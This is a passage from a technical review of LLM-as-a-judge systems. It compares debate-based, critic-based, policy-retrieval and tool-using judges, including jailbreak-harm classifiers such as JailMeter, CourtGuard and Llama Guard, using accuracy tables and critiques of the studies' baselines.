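| One round | 0.696 | $2.87 |
| Two rounds | 0.714 | $3.60 |
| Three rounds | 0.733 | $4.13 |
| Four rounds | 0.726 | $4.36 |
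| Five rounds | 0.722 | $4.66 |
| Three rounds, without choosing safety aspects | 0.724 | $3.84 |

The first round accounts for about three-quarters of the gain from debate. The decline after three rounds is small enough to be due to chance, though Lin and colleagues think longer debates introduce noise. Choosing safety aspects in advance adds only 0.009 to the full debate's score.

The judge alone, at 0.520, is the closest thing in the table to a plain prompt. Lin and colleagues also compared the pipeline with two single-call judges on the same small models, one using a simple scoring prompt and the other a detailed rubric similar to the final judge's. The pipeline agreed with people more than either judge did, which is fairly good evidence that its advantage doesn't come from the rubric alone.

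None of these single judges used as much computation as the pipeline. A three-round debate costs about as much as three verdicts from the version without debate, or nearly seven from the judge alone, and a developer could take a vote among those verdicts instead. The only baseline with a similar cost was JailJudge, which also combines several verdicts. It did no better than the version without debate, so extra calls evidently don't guarantee better agreement. But JailJudge has its own prompts and its own definition of harm, so its result doesn't show how well a vote among copies of the same judge would do.

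The study also never removes only the critic or only the defender, or makes either one neutral. A critic alone might do just as well, or it might make the judge too strict. The improvement for small models can therefore reasonably be credited to the exchange as a whole, but not specifically to the opposed roles.

### Critics that check the evidence

The *JailMeter* pipeline uses critics differently. Its five agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini, criticise the evidence before anybody gives a verdict. One agent splits the reply into pieces, and an extraction agent selects those that answer the harmful request. A relevance agent then checks whether the selection really answers the request, and a conciseness agent objects to padding. The extraction agent revises its selection until a combined score stops improving:

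quality = relevance − β × (1 − conciseness)

where β sets the penalty for padding. The evaluation agent sees only the final selection, so it can't be distracted by a disclaimer or a story around it.

The test set has 330 replies, 73 of them harmful, and leaves out obvious refusals. The published accuracies correspond to these numbers of errors:

| Agents | Wrong verdicts |
| --- | --- |
| Evaluation only | 40 |
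| Evaluation, with evidence selected once | 30 |
| The same, with the relevance critic | 28 |
| The same, with the conciseness critic | 27 |
| Full pipeline with both critics | 9 |

Each critic alone prevents two or three errors, but together they prevent 21, probably because an extraction agent can satisfy the relevance critic alone by keeping everything and the conciseness critic alone by removing too much. Removing either critic from the full pipeline therefore loses 18 or 19 correct verdicts. Crediting each critic with that whole loss counts their joint effect twice, a problem with removal ablations when agents depend on each other.

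The effect of using both critics is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if the version with only the conciseness critic and the full pipeline never made the same mistake, McNemar's test would give z = 18/√36 = 3, and any overlap in their mistakes would make z larger. However, the full pipeline uses more calls, and Huang and colleagues report no vote over repeated verdicts from the evaluation agent. They also wrote the definition of harm and the pipeline that applies it, which gives the pipeline an advantage over the eight earlier methods.

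### Trained safety classifiers

A trained classifier is the cheapest alternative. Llama Guard, Meta's family of safety models, reads the conversation once and labels it safe or unsafe. Developers can also use a multi-agent judge to label training data and then train a small model to imitate it. Liu and colleagues did this with Llama-2-7B, and Huang and colleagues with Qwen2.5-7B. These are the F1 scores:

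| Test set | Multi-agent judge | Method based on Llama Guard | Model trained on the multi-agent judge's verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JAILJUDGE, mixed requests | 0.913 | 0.765 | 0.879 |
| JBB Behaviors | 0.961 | 0.976 | 0.985 |
| JAILJUDGE, ten languages | 0.679 | 0.491 | 0.451 |
| WildTest | 0.676 | 0.703 | 0.731 |
| JailMeter | 0.939 | 0 | 0.892 |

The first four rows use Llama Guard 3, which beat the multi-agent judge on two sets. On the JailMeter set, a keyword filter combined with Llama Guard caught none of the 73 harmful replies. Its accuracy was still 77.9%, because that share of the replies was harmless.

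Llama Guard's results vary so much that no single comparison can show how good it is. On JBB Behaviors, the first Llama Guard had an F1 of 0.635 and Llama Guard 3 had 0.976. HAJailBench starts from the same 100 harmful goals, yet in the first version of the HAJailBench study, Llama Guard 3 had a kappa of 0.017, barely better than chance. The replies in HAJailBench may be harder to classify, but a different definition of harm or a problem with the classifier's setup seems just as likely. The current version of the study reports a kappa of 0.351 for the best trained classifier.

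Models trained to imitate a pipeline can keep much of its benefit in a single call. Training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on the JailMeter set from 81.7% to 95.2%, compared with 97.3% for the full pipeline and 87.9% for its evaluation agent alone. The model trained by Liu and colleagues did much worse than its teacher in other languages, where its training was limited. A developer may therefore need the agents only to create the training data, as long as the replies the trained model judges resemble that data.

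Xu and colleagues compared seven judges on 300 items from JailbreakBench, a public test set, with labels from three human experts. The multi-agent judge, taken from JailJudge, uses three voting agents, so the comparison does not directly test critics and defenders. This judge agreed most closely with the experts, with an F1 of 0.99. Llama Guard reached 0.90, ran 47 times faster and used 18 times fewer tokens. The multi-agent judge's count of harmful replies was within one of the experts' count, while Llama Guard's was off by 25.

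The two both scored 0.80 on Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to several raters, while the human experts scored 0.84. This is hard to reconcile with an F1 of 0.99. If the F1 score is based on the experts' majority verdict, a judge that almost always matches that verdict should agree with individual experts more than they agree with one another. The lead over Llama Guard may therefore be smaller than the F1 scores suggest.

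A judge's speed matters a great deal in large-scale safety testing. If Llama Guard took one second per reply, it would need about 13 hours to judge 48,000 replies one at a time, and a judge 47 times slower would need 26 days. Xu and colleagues made more than 48,000 jailbreak attempts for their own review. They used a single GPT-4o judge as their main judge instead of the multi-agent one, checked it with Llama Guard, and had people decide the cases where the two disagreed.

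## Rule checks by models and by code

A rule-checking agent can be a model that reads a rubric or policy, a model that looks up evidence before it decides, or a program that tests a condition. For the summary of the warehouse fire, they might work like this:

| Who or what checks | Example | What the check can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A model reading a rubric | It reads that a summary with an unsupported claim can get at most 3, and decides whether the sentence about wiring breaks that rule | An unsupported claim that sounds plausible |
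| A model that looks up evidence | It searches for other reports on the cause of the fire | The difference between a true claim and one that the article supports |
| A program | It counts the sentences and confirms that the score is a whole number from 1 to 5 | Whether any of the sentences is true |

Looking up evidence could even make this verdict worse. If a later report confirmed that faulty wiring caused the fire, the model might approve the summary even though the article presented the wiring as only one possible cause.

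When a model applies a rule, the wording matters a great deal. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested judges on explanations that LLMs gave for denying requests. An explanation can give a true reason and still be bad advice, for example if the request would also fail for another reason. An exact check established whether changing the facts named in each explanation would get the request approved. Three LLM judges rated 84 to 89% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5 when asked whether the reasons were correct. These ratings barely separated explanations whose changes would have worked from the others, with an AUC of 0.56 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. When one of the judges, Luna, rated whether the change would work, its AUC was 0.96, but the researchers needed the exact check to learn that Luna's ratings on that question were reliable.

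A program gives the same result every time, and a persuasive explanation has no effect on it. But it can only test what a developer can express as code, and the code may be wrong.

### Agentic Reward Modeling

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, combined several checks with a reward model, a model trained on people's preferences that gives each answer a numerical score. Reward models tend to favour long, polished answers and overlook factual errors. The system, RewardAgent, works as follows:

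1. A router, which is an LLM, reads the user's instruction and a short description of each check. It selects the factuality check if answers are likely to contain factual claims, and the constraint check if the instruction sets requirements such as a length or format.
2. The factuality check compares two answers and identifies a key point on which they contradict each other. It writes a search query about that point, gathers evidence and scores both answers. The evidence comes either from a search engine or from what the model already knows.
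3. The constraint check lists the requirements that code can test, such as "at least 300 words" or "no commas". An LLM writes a short Python program for each one. If a program crashes, the LLM sees the error message and rewrites it. Each program returns 1 or 0, and the check's score is the average.
4. A final step adds these results to the preference score.

The general formula is

r(x, y) = λ × r_RM(x, y) + Σ wᵢ × aᵢ(x, y)

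where x is the instruction, y is the answer, r_RM is the preference score, and each aᵢ is the result of a check that the router selected. Peng and colleagues set λ and all the weights wᵢ to 1.

In an invented example, answer A has a preference score of 0.7, fails the factuality check and meets one of two constraints, so its total is 0.7 + 0 + 0.5 = 1.2. Answer B has a preference score of 0.6, passes the factuality check and meets both constraints, so its total is 0.6 + 1 + 1 = 2.6. With equal weights, a score on a larger scale has more influence on the total. The paper describes the factuality score as 0 or 1, but the printed prompt specifies a score from 1 to 10, so anyone rebuilding the system would have to work out how to convert it.

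Both checks are limited by design. The factuality check covers only the differences between two answers, which reduces the number of searches but misses any error the answers share. Shared errors don't affect the choice between the two answers, but missing them makes the check unsuitable for deciding whether a single answer is acceptable. The constraint check leaves out tone and style, which are hard to test with code.

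Peng and colleagues tested RewardAgent on parts of RM-Bench and JudgeBench and on IFBench, a new set of 444 pairs in which one answer meets every constraint and the other breaks at least one. The reward model alone averaged 56.5%. With GPT-4o mini running the checks, RewardAgent averaged 72.5%, higher than any single judge in the comparison. The IFBench result may overstate the system's accuracy, because the researchers also used automated verification to decide which answers met the constraints.

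The ablation replaced each check with a single call in which the same LLM simply scored the answer. These are the accuracies with GPT-4o mini:

| Version | RM-Bench (%) | JudgeBench (%) | IFBench (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | 73.1 | 68.2 | 75.5 |
| Plain score instead of the factuality check | 54.0 | 52.9 | 73.6 |
| Plain score instead of the constraint check | 74.7 | 66.2 | 60.4 |
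| Plain scores instead of both | 55.4 | 58.8 | 58.8 |
| Only the relevant check, chosen by the researchers | 76.7 | 70.1 | 77.5 |

Replacing the checks with plain scores is more informative than removing them, because it shows whether the checking procedure is better than another opinion from the same model. With both checks replaced, the system averaged 57.7%, barely above the reward model alone. The other opinion therefore added about one point, and the checking procedures added about 15. However, the procedures also use more calls, and Peng and colleagues didn't test an average of several plain scores.

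Each check helped mainly on the test sets that measure what it checks. The factuality check added 19 points on RM-Bench and 15 on JudgeBench, but only 2 on IFBench. The constraint check added 15 points on IFBench, and replacing it slightly raised the RM-Bench score.

The last row shows that a weak router can cancel the benefit of a good check by running unnecessary checks or skipping necessary ones. Choosing the right check by hand made little difference with GPT-4o mini, but with Llama3-8B as the main model, it raised accuracy on JudgeBench from 52.9% to 73.1%.

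The factuality results above relied on the model's stored knowledge, without a search engine. Adding Google search lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy on JudgeBench from 68.2% to 60.7%, and its overall average from 72.5% to 70.3%. Peng and colleagues suspect that the search results contained irrelevant material. Because the factuality check without search added no new evidence, its benefit probably came from making the model identify the disputed point and draw on its stored knowledge before giving a score.

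They also used the Llama version of RewardAgent to choose training examples for a 7-billion-parameter model. When the examples were the model's own answers, training on RewardAgent's choices gave better results than training on the reward model's. Scores rose from 52.7 to 58.2 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, and from 51.6 to 55.3 on TriviaQA. With answers from other models, the advantage was smaller, and the reward model's choices did better on three of the seven tests.

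### Policy text in CourtGuard

The constraint check can take its rules from the user's instruction, but judges of harmful output usually depend on a policy that someone else wrote and that may change. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) stores policies in a searchable database and has the agents base their arguments on them.

The database holds OpenAI's usage policies and a safety standard from MLCommons, an industry group. The researchers condensed the standard from 53 pages to five. A program splits the text into overlapping passages of about 1,000 characters. For each reply under review, it finds the three passages closest in meaning to the request and the reply. An attack agent and a defender are given these passages and argue for two rounds. The judge reads the same passages and the debate, then gives one score from 1 to 3 for breaking policy and another for practical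 danger. A program adds the two scores. A total of 2 or 3 means safe, 4 means borderline, and 5 or 6 means unsafe.

The program applies the thresholds without error, but the earlier steps depend on the search and the models. If the relevant rule isn't among the three passages the search returns, none of the agents can cite it. For example, if a harmful reply is written as fiction, the search might return a passage about creative writing instead of the rule the reply breaks.

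The table shows accuracy on 1,785 replies from eight test sets:

| Method | GPT-OSS-20B (%) | Llama-3-70B (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single judge that gives reasons | 83.6 | 85.0 |
| Three judges with merged scores | 84.3 | 85.7 |
| CourtGuard, one round | 85.3 | 84.2 |
| CourtGuard, two rounds | 85.5 | 85.5 |

With Llama, three independent judges did as well as CourtGuard's two-round debate, which takes five calls. With GPT-OSS, CourtGuard led the three judges by about one point. The three judges didn't receive the policy text with either model, so the policies alone could explain that lead.

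Suleymanov and colleagues also report higher figures after correcting labels they considered wrong, including 14.7% of those in one test set. They changed a label only if three reviewers agreed with CourtGuard's reasoning. But the reviewers saw only cases where CourtGuard disagreed with the label, so the corrections could raise CourtGuard's score more than the other methods' scores.

The ablation varies the policy text. These are averages over three of the test sets:

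| Version | GPT-OSS-20B (%) | Llama-3-70B (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debate without policy text | 82.0 | 84.0 |
| MLCommons standard only, two rounds | 83.6 | 83.2 |
| Both policies, one round | 88.1 | 85.2 |
| Both policies, two rounds | 87.2 | 86.9 |

Adding the MLCommons standard raised GPT-OSS's score by less than two points and slightly lowered Llama's. Adding OpenAI's policies as well raised both scores by about four points, perhaps because the two policies together come closer to the definitions of harm used to label the test data. A second round of debate improved Llama's score and slightly lowered GPT-OSS's.

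The version without policy text also differs in that its judge scores only practical danger, from 1 to 3, so the prompt and the scale both change. More importantly, no version keeps the policy text and removes the debate. A single judge that reads the same three passages might do just as well.

Results on 850 replies to jailbreak attempts, which three people had labelled using the MLCommons standard, make this more likely. CourtGuard with GPT-OSS was 91.8% accurate after one round. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, which is trained to apply whatever policy its prompt contains, reached 91.9% in a single pass. A GPT-OSS judge without the policy reached 78.8%. But the policy text can't be the whole explanation, because JailJudge, also running on GPT-OSS, reached 91.9% without it. Two of the nine attack types also have identical results for every judge, so the researchers may have counted one set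 of 100 replies twice.

### Changing the policy

Keeping the policy outside the model lets a developer replace it without retraining. To test this, Suleymanov and colleagues replaced the safety policies with Wikipedia's rules on vandalism and had CourtGuard judge 100 edits, half of them vandalism. One edit added a clause about the pawn being "the weak person in a game of chess". CourtGuard labeled the edit vandalism because it repeated what the article already covered and had no encyclopedic purpose.

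CourtGuard was right about 90 edits. GPT-OSS-20B, the model CourtGuard runs on, was right about 86 when working alone, and GPT-OSS-Safeguard was right about 90. Both single judges had the core of the vandalism policy in their prompts. Replacing the policy therefore works, but it works almost as well with one call and no debate. CourtGuard's lead over GPT-OSS-20B could also be chance. Even if it corrected four of that model's verdicts and spoiled none, four changes would all go the same way one time in eight if each were equally likely to help or hurt.

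The experiment also didn't test a judge without the policy. GPT-OSS probably learned a lot about Wikipedia vandalism in training, so it isn't clear how much the policy text helped. A more demanding test would change one rule and check whether the verdicts that depend on it change too. Suleymanov and colleagues give a good example of a health company that wants to allow general wellness advice but not diagnoses. They don't report testing it.

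CourtGuard also judged 33 cases using European privacy and copyright law in place of the original policies. A legal expert agreed with 31 of the results (93.9%). The expert was reviewing CourtGuard's verdicts and reasoning, and people may agree with a reasoned answer more often than they would reach it themselves.

### Score caps and verification steps in a production system

A developer can also write stricter rules into the judge's own prompt. Wahi tried this with a judge that rated the quality of code in 54 directories from 1 to 5. After each round, Wahi compared the judge's scores with reference scores and changed the prompt:

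| Round | Change | Exact agreement | Mean absolute error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Baseline rubric | 46.3% (25 directories) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 44.4% (24) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score cap for memory leaks in server code | 46.3% (25) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Verification steps | 44.4% (24) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score cap for a similar leak in interface code | 42.6% (23) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 51.9% (28) | 0.57 |

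After four rounds of new rules, the judge's exact agreement with the reference scores was no higher than at the start. Agreement rose only when Wahi kept every word of the rubric and made the judge write its reasons before its score.

Wahi gives the gain as 9.3 points, but measures it from round 5, the worst of the six. The judge matched three more directories than it did with the original prompt. If only three verdicts had changed, all three would have changed in the same direction by chance about a quarter of the time. The fall in the average error, from 0.67 to 0.57, is somewhat better evidence of improvement.

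The result also calls for caution because it comes from one author's report on a private production system, with one run per prompt and one model family. Engineers scored only 15 of the 54 directories. A model adjusted to match the engineers' scores labelled the other 39, so most of the table measures agreement between models. Wahi had also tuned the prompt on 15 directories, where it reached 80% agreement. If those 15 are among the 54, the judge matched about 16 of the remaining 39, or 41%.

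The score caps were only instructions in the prompt, so the judge could still miss a leak or decide that the cap didn't apply. Wahi's proposed four-agent judge would make such caps mandatory, but it hasn't been tested.

The same report lists 13 times that automatic gates rejected or reversed a change in about 50 rounds of prompt editing. Six of the changes had been approved by a model but lowered the measured pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Three added instructions for an agent to read files or run commands. Two added too many examples, though the agent's instructions seem to have allowed more than the gate did. In another case, the prompt had lost its rubric, although Wahi writes elsewhere that the automatic selection accepted that prompt and a human caught the problem.

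These records are evidence that developers run such gates in deployed systems and that the gates stop some bad changes. They don't measure a judge's accuracy, because the gates checked edits to prompts rather than verdicts. The report also doesn't count the bad changes that the gates let through.

### Reasons before or after the score

Whether the score or the reasons come first can matter because a language model writes its output in sequence, so reasons that come after the score can justify it but can't change it. *LLM as a Scorer* (2024) found that scores for dialogue were sensitive to the order in which the prompt asked for the outputs. The order may matter less for models that reason privately before they answer, since they consider the text before they write the score.

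Giving reasons before the verdict doesn't help every judge. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had two fairly small models, Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B, decide whether answers to medical and scientific questions met the criteria in a rubric. The judges gave reasons before the verdict, after it or not at all. Giving reasons after the verdict was the most accurate approach in five of eight settings. It also made the judges more lenient than giving reasons first did. They recognised more of the criteria that an answer met, but missed more of those it failed.

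Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write an inaccurate critique and then base a wrong verdict on it. This is a reasonable explanation for small models and doesn't conflict with Wahi's result for a stronger one. But Zhang and colleagues took their correct labels from a vote among three larger models, so neither study shows clearly which order produces verdicts that agree better with people's.

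Feng and colleagues removed the explanation altogether. Most judges contradicted themselves more often, and on the hard questions Qwen3-30B's inconsistency rose by 52%. The strongest models, such as DeepSeek-V3, were as consistent as before or more so. This result concerns consistency, not accuracy, and it doesn't compare explaining before the verdict with explaining after it. Since changing that order needs no extra calls, a developer should try both orders with the single judge before adding an agent to check its reasoning.

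### When a rule check adds information

A rule check adds information when it gives the judge something that wasn't in its prompt, such as the result of running a program or a relevant passage from a policy the judge hasn't seen. Search results add information only if they are relevant to the question, which probably explains why Google search made RewardAgent worse.

When a model rereads a rule that the judge already has, the check mostly repeats an instruction. Wahi's first five prompts show that adding rules to a prompt can achieve little. In the Wikipedia test, the single judge already had the policy, and finding and arguing over passages from it produced only four more correct verdicts.

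RewardAgent's factuality check falls between these cases. Without a search engine, it used only what the model already knew, yet it was far more accurate than a plain score because it directed the model to one disputed fact. A narrower question can therefore improve accuracy even without new evidence. The fair baseline for such a check is a single judge that answers the same narrow question before giving its verdict.

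In the fire example, a program can enforce the rule that an unsupported claim limits the score to 3, but a model still has to decide whether the claim about wiring is unsupported. If the lenient judge makes that decision alone, the program will act on its mistake. A more useful check would require a model to quote the sentence in the article that supports each claim, and a program to confirm that the quotation appears there. The program still couldn't tell whether the sentence supports the claim, but the judge would have the fire chief's statement that the wiring was only a possible cause.

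## Published agent systems against trained single judges

In the November 2026 version of their survey, You and colleagues compare RewardAgent with four other agent systems and three trained single judges on RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. These are the overall accuracies:

| Judge | How it works | RewardBench (%) | RM-Bench (%) | JudgeBench (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TIR-Judge | One model that learned to write and run code while judging | 89.1 | 83.7 | 66.7 |
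| RewardAgent | A reward model plus factuality and constraint checks | 87.6 | 64.9 | 51.9 |
| Multi-Agent Verification | Several verifiers each approve or reject one aspect of an answer, and a program adds up the approvals | 82.9 | 66.9 | 44.8 |
| VerifiAgent | An agent checks an answer for completeness and consistency, then picks a tool to test it | 68.9 | 60.4 | 45.5 |
| Themis | A reward model that calls tools such as a calculator | 52.0 | 50.2 | 51.1 |
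| RRM | Trained single judge | 82.2 | 70.4 | 67.0 |
| RM-R1 | Trained single judge | 80.1 | 72.4 | 67.7 |
| Think-RM | Trained single judge | 86.0 | 73.9 | 64.6 |

The last three are models with about 7 billion parameters. Their developers trained them to reason in writing, without tools or other agents, before they choose an answer.

On RM-Bench, TIR-Judge scores about ten points higher than the best single judge, but the other four agent systems score below all three single judges. On JudgeBench, those four score between 44.8% and 51.9%, close to chance, and RM-R1 scores highest. You et al. conclude that agents are not uniformly better.

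The survey's JudgeBench score for TIR-Judge seems to come from a different version of the model than its other scores. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the jailbreak reviewers) introduced several versions of TIR-Judge. The survey's RewardBench and RM-Bench scores belong to an 8-billion-parameter version that compares two answers directly, but its JudgeBench score matches a 4-billion-parameter version that scores each answer separately. The larger version scored 72.0% on JudgeBench, which would put TIR-Judge ahead of RM-R1 there too.

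That result supports letting a judge run code, but it isn't evidence for multi-agent critique, because TIR-Judge is a single model. None of the five systems has an agent that attacks or defends a judge's verdict. Multi-Agent Verification runs the most agents in parallel, but they don't read one another's findings.

### The missing baseline

The survey's table ranks whole systems and doesn't include scores for the same base models on their own, so it can't show how much the agents add. The systems also differ in base model and in amount of training, which ranged from 10,000 examples for Think-RM to 420,000 for RRM. The scores for TIR-Judge and the three single judges match a table by TIR-Judge's developers, while You and colleagues reproduced scores for the other systems.

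Xu and colleagues supply that run for Qwen3-8B, the model behind TIR-Judge, Multi-Agent Verification and VerifiAgent. They also ran RewardAgent on it. Combining their figures with the survey's gives a more useful comparison:

| Judge, all on Qwen3-8B | RewardBench (%) | RM-Bench (%) | JudgeBench (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain, scoring each answer separately | 79.2 | 69.3 | 64.9 |
| Multi-Agent Verification | 82.9 | 66.9 | 44.8 |
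| VerifiAgent | 68.9 | 60.4 | 45.5 |
| Plain, comparing the two answers | 87.0 | 77.9 | 67.5 |
| The same, with a code tool but no training | 86.2 | 77.3 | 65.9 |
| RewardAgent, with a separate reward model | 87.7 | 69.7 | 59.4 |
| TIR-Judge, comparing the two answers | 89.1 | 83.7 | 72.0 |

A plain Qwen3-8B that compares the two answers beats all three trained single judges on RewardBench and RM-Bench, and is 0.2 points behind RM-R1 on JudgeBench. Much of TIR-Judge's lead over those judges therefore comes from its base model. TIR-Judge improves on plain Qwen3-8B by 2.1 points on RewardBench, 5.8 on RM-Bench and 4.5 on JudgeBench.

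Comparing the answers instead of scoring them separately, which needs no agents at all, was worth 7.8 points on RewardBench and 8.6 on RM-Bench.

Multi-Agent Verification and VerifiAgent check one answer at a time, so the first row is probably their fairest baseline. Multi-Agent Verification beats it on RewardBench but trails by 20 points on JudgeBench. Its 44.8% there is worse than guessing, which suggests a problem with ties, since a system that adds up approvals will often give both answers the same total. Xu and colleagues gave half credit for a tie when judges scored answers separately. If You and colleagues counted ties as errors, part of the 20-point gap comes from this difference in scoring.

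RewardAgent looks no better than a trained single judge. In the survey, it uses the reward model ArmoRM, which alone has published scores of 90.3% on RewardBench and 67.7% on RM-Bench, both about three points higher than RewardAgent's. Peng and colleagues reported large gains with GPT-4o mini, while the survey used two smaller models. Their own run with Llama3-8B reached only 52.9% on JudgeBench, close to the survey's 51.9%.

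The trained single judges also improve with size. The 32-billion-parameter versions of RRM and RM-R1 beat TIR-Judge on all three benchmarks without running any code. They have four times as many parameters as TIR-Judge, so this is weak evidence about the value of running code, but for a developer who can run several calls to a small model, one call to a larger model is also worth considering.

### What TIR-Judge learned

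TIR-Judge can write a short Python program, run it, read the output and continue reasoning, up to three times per verdict. In one example, a user asked for a letter in capitals with at least 40 uses of the letter O. TIR-Judge's program counted 58 in the first answer and 60 in the second, and found that the second wasn't all in capitals, so TIR-Judge chose the first. Plain Qwen3-8B, counting without running code, got 23 and 20. It then chose the second answer for having more, although its own count for that answer was lower.

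Giving Qwen3-8B the same tool without training slightly lowered its accuracy on all three benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Flash also did worse with the code tool, falling from 93.4% to 90.1% on RewardBench, partly because it sometimes kept calling the tool until it reached the limit.

Xu and colleagues therefore trained the model by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs so that the model produces more of them. The reward for each verdict is

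R = R_c × (0.1 + 0.9 × V)

where R_c is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. V is 1 only if the output has the right format and any code runs without errors within the three-call limit. A correct verdict with broken code thus earns 0.1 instead of 1. On safety and general chat questions, the model gets the full reward only if it doesn't use the tool, which teaches it when code is unnecessary.

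The gain over plain Qwen3-8B reflects both this training and the use of code. To separate the two, Xu and colleagues trained another judge on the same data without letting it use code. The version with code did better on reasoning and on following instructions, while the text-only version did slightly better on RM-Bench's chat and safety questions. This is good evidence that code helps where a program can check the answer.

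### When the judge can inspect the result

RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench supply only a question and two answers, so they barely test an agent's ability to find evidence. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability with 516 records of AI agents attempting 155 tasks, such as researching a question on the web, sorting files, changing a database or editing slides. The judge must decide whether each attempt succeeded.

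A plain judge reads only the record of what the agent did. In the other condition, the judge is also a single model working alone, but it can inspect the final files, database or screen, which the researchers recreate by replaying the agent's actions. For research questions, it can visit web pages.

Shi and colleagues report F1 averaged over seven sets of tasks. Their published error rates imply that a judge that accepted everything would score about 67, so F1 makes lenient judges look better than they are here. The table therefore also gives balanced accuracy, calculated from the same error rates. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that the judge identifies correctly, and guessing gives 50%.

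| Judge | F1, record only | F1, with access | Balanced accuracy, record only (%) | Balanced accuracy, with access (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | 59.0 | 72.4 | 60.7 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 | 64.6 | 75.1 |

Access raises balanced accuracy by 10 to 12 points, much more than most critique pipelines do. With access, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best judge without access, which had an F1 of 75.1. GPT-5 mini with access scored slightly lower than Gemini.

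The improvement was largest for office documents. GPT-5 mini recognised 33% of successful slide edits from the record alone and 71% with access, while accepting only slightly more of the failed edits. The three office sets contain a fifth of the records but account for three-sevenths of the overall score. Weighting each set by its size lowers GPT-5 mini's F1 gain from 13.4 points to 9.5 but raises DeepSeek's from 12.9 to 13.7.

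In a smaller test of four more models on three sets of tasks, F1 rose with access in 11 of 12 comparisons, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 69.8 to 62.7 on file tasks. DeepSeek remained lenient even with access, accepting 49% of failed file tasks and 57% of failed database tasks.

Most of DeepSeek's remaining errors occurred after it had called the right tools. Depending on the task, 78 to 100% of them came from misreading the output or drawing the wrong conclusion from it. In one case, an agent had to move every file with duplicate content into a folder, but left one copy of each behind. The judge found the leftover copies, recognized that a strict reading of the task ruled them out, and accepted the work anyway because the agent's interpretation was "defensible". An attack agent that argued for the strict reading might have prevented this, but Shi and colleagues tested only single judges.

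### New evidence or a better procedure

The judges with access also used more computation, and Shi and colleagues don't report results for a vote among plain judges. Extra computation alone is unlikely to explain the gain, since voting can't reveal a file that isn't in the record. More reasoning also didn't consistently help judges that had access. GPT-5 mini's F1 was 72.4 at low effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high, and DeepSeek did no better with its thinking mode on.

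It is harder to tell whether the judge has to find the evidence itself or could be given it in the prompt. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) has some relevant results on the three benchmarks, with RewardBench 2 in place of the original RewardBench. Its judge has a folder of rubrics, checklists and checking programs. The judge opens the ones that suit the question, notes its evidence for each criterion and then decides. In some runs the folder also holds material about the particular question, such as a reference answer, constraints or a checker's results.

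| Set-up, all on Qwen3.5-27B | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain judge | 81.1 | 89.8 | 80.8 |
| Plain judge with a code tool | 82.7 | 88.7 | 79.5 |
| General material in the prompt | 77.7 | 86.3 | 78.9 |
| General and question-specific material in the prompt | 84.6 | 74.9 | 86.6 |
| Skill-RM, general material | 85.0 | 91.5 | 82.1 |
| Skill-RM, general and question-specific material | 86.0 | 91.5 | 89.7 |
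| RewardAgent | 82.0 | 80.5 | 66.3 |

On JudgeBench, the procedure alone added 1.3 points, which could easily be chance. Putting the question-specific material in the plain judge's prompt added 5.8, and using both added 8.9, so most of the benefit came from the new information. But on RM-Bench, putting the same material in the prompt lowered the plain judge's score by 15 points, while Skill-RM's score did not fall. A judge that can choose what to read may therefore avoid some of the harm from irrelevant text. Skill-RM takes more steps than the plain judge, and Chen and colleagues don't compare it with a vote.

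RewardAgent again did worse than the plain judge on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, this time on a much stronger model.

### How much room strong single judges leave

Scores for the newest proprietary models on these three benchmarks are scarce. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes RewardBench as close to saturation, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had already reached 93.4% on it in 2025.

For the other two, the plain Qwen3.5-27B is the best guide, at 89.8% on RM-Bench and 80.8% on JudgeBench. The leading models of late 2026 are probably better judges than this mid-sized open model, but larger models don't always score higher. In the same tests, Qwen3.5-122B scored only 67.1% on JudgeBench as a plain judge and 85.2% with Skill-RM. A gap that large suggests that the plain prompt didn't suit the model, and a developer who looked only at these two scores would greatly overestimate what Skill-RM adds.

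Judges can still improve on JudgeBench, but critique helps only if it reverses wrong verdicts at a much higher rate than right ones. By the break-even rule for flips, the ratio of these rates must exceed 4.2 for a judge with 80.8% accuracy and about 14 for one with 93.4%.

In tests on other tasks, newer proprietary models still often err on ambiguous items. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* reports that, at low reasoning effort, Claude Sonnet 5 was right on 96.4% of items in a classification task and GPT-5.6 Terra on 95.1%. They were right on only 63.1% and 62.4% of the ambiguous items. A critic will have difficulty helping when the right answer is in doubt.

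*Legal Research Bench* (2026) reports agreement with legal experts at a kappa of 0.726 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 0.715 for GPT-5.4. The Gemini and Claude judges wrongly rejected work more than three times as often as they wrongly accepted it. An attack agent that argued for rejection would probably make these judges worse, and one that defended the work might be more useful.

Strong judges also tend to make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that frontier judges from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42 on RewardBench. By a standard formula, six such judges are worth only

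6 / (1 + 5 × 0.42) ≈ 1.9

independent ones, close to the paper's own estimate of 1.88. Adding five weaker open models raised that estimate to 3.83, because their errors were different, but the more independent panel did not always have the most accurate majority vote.

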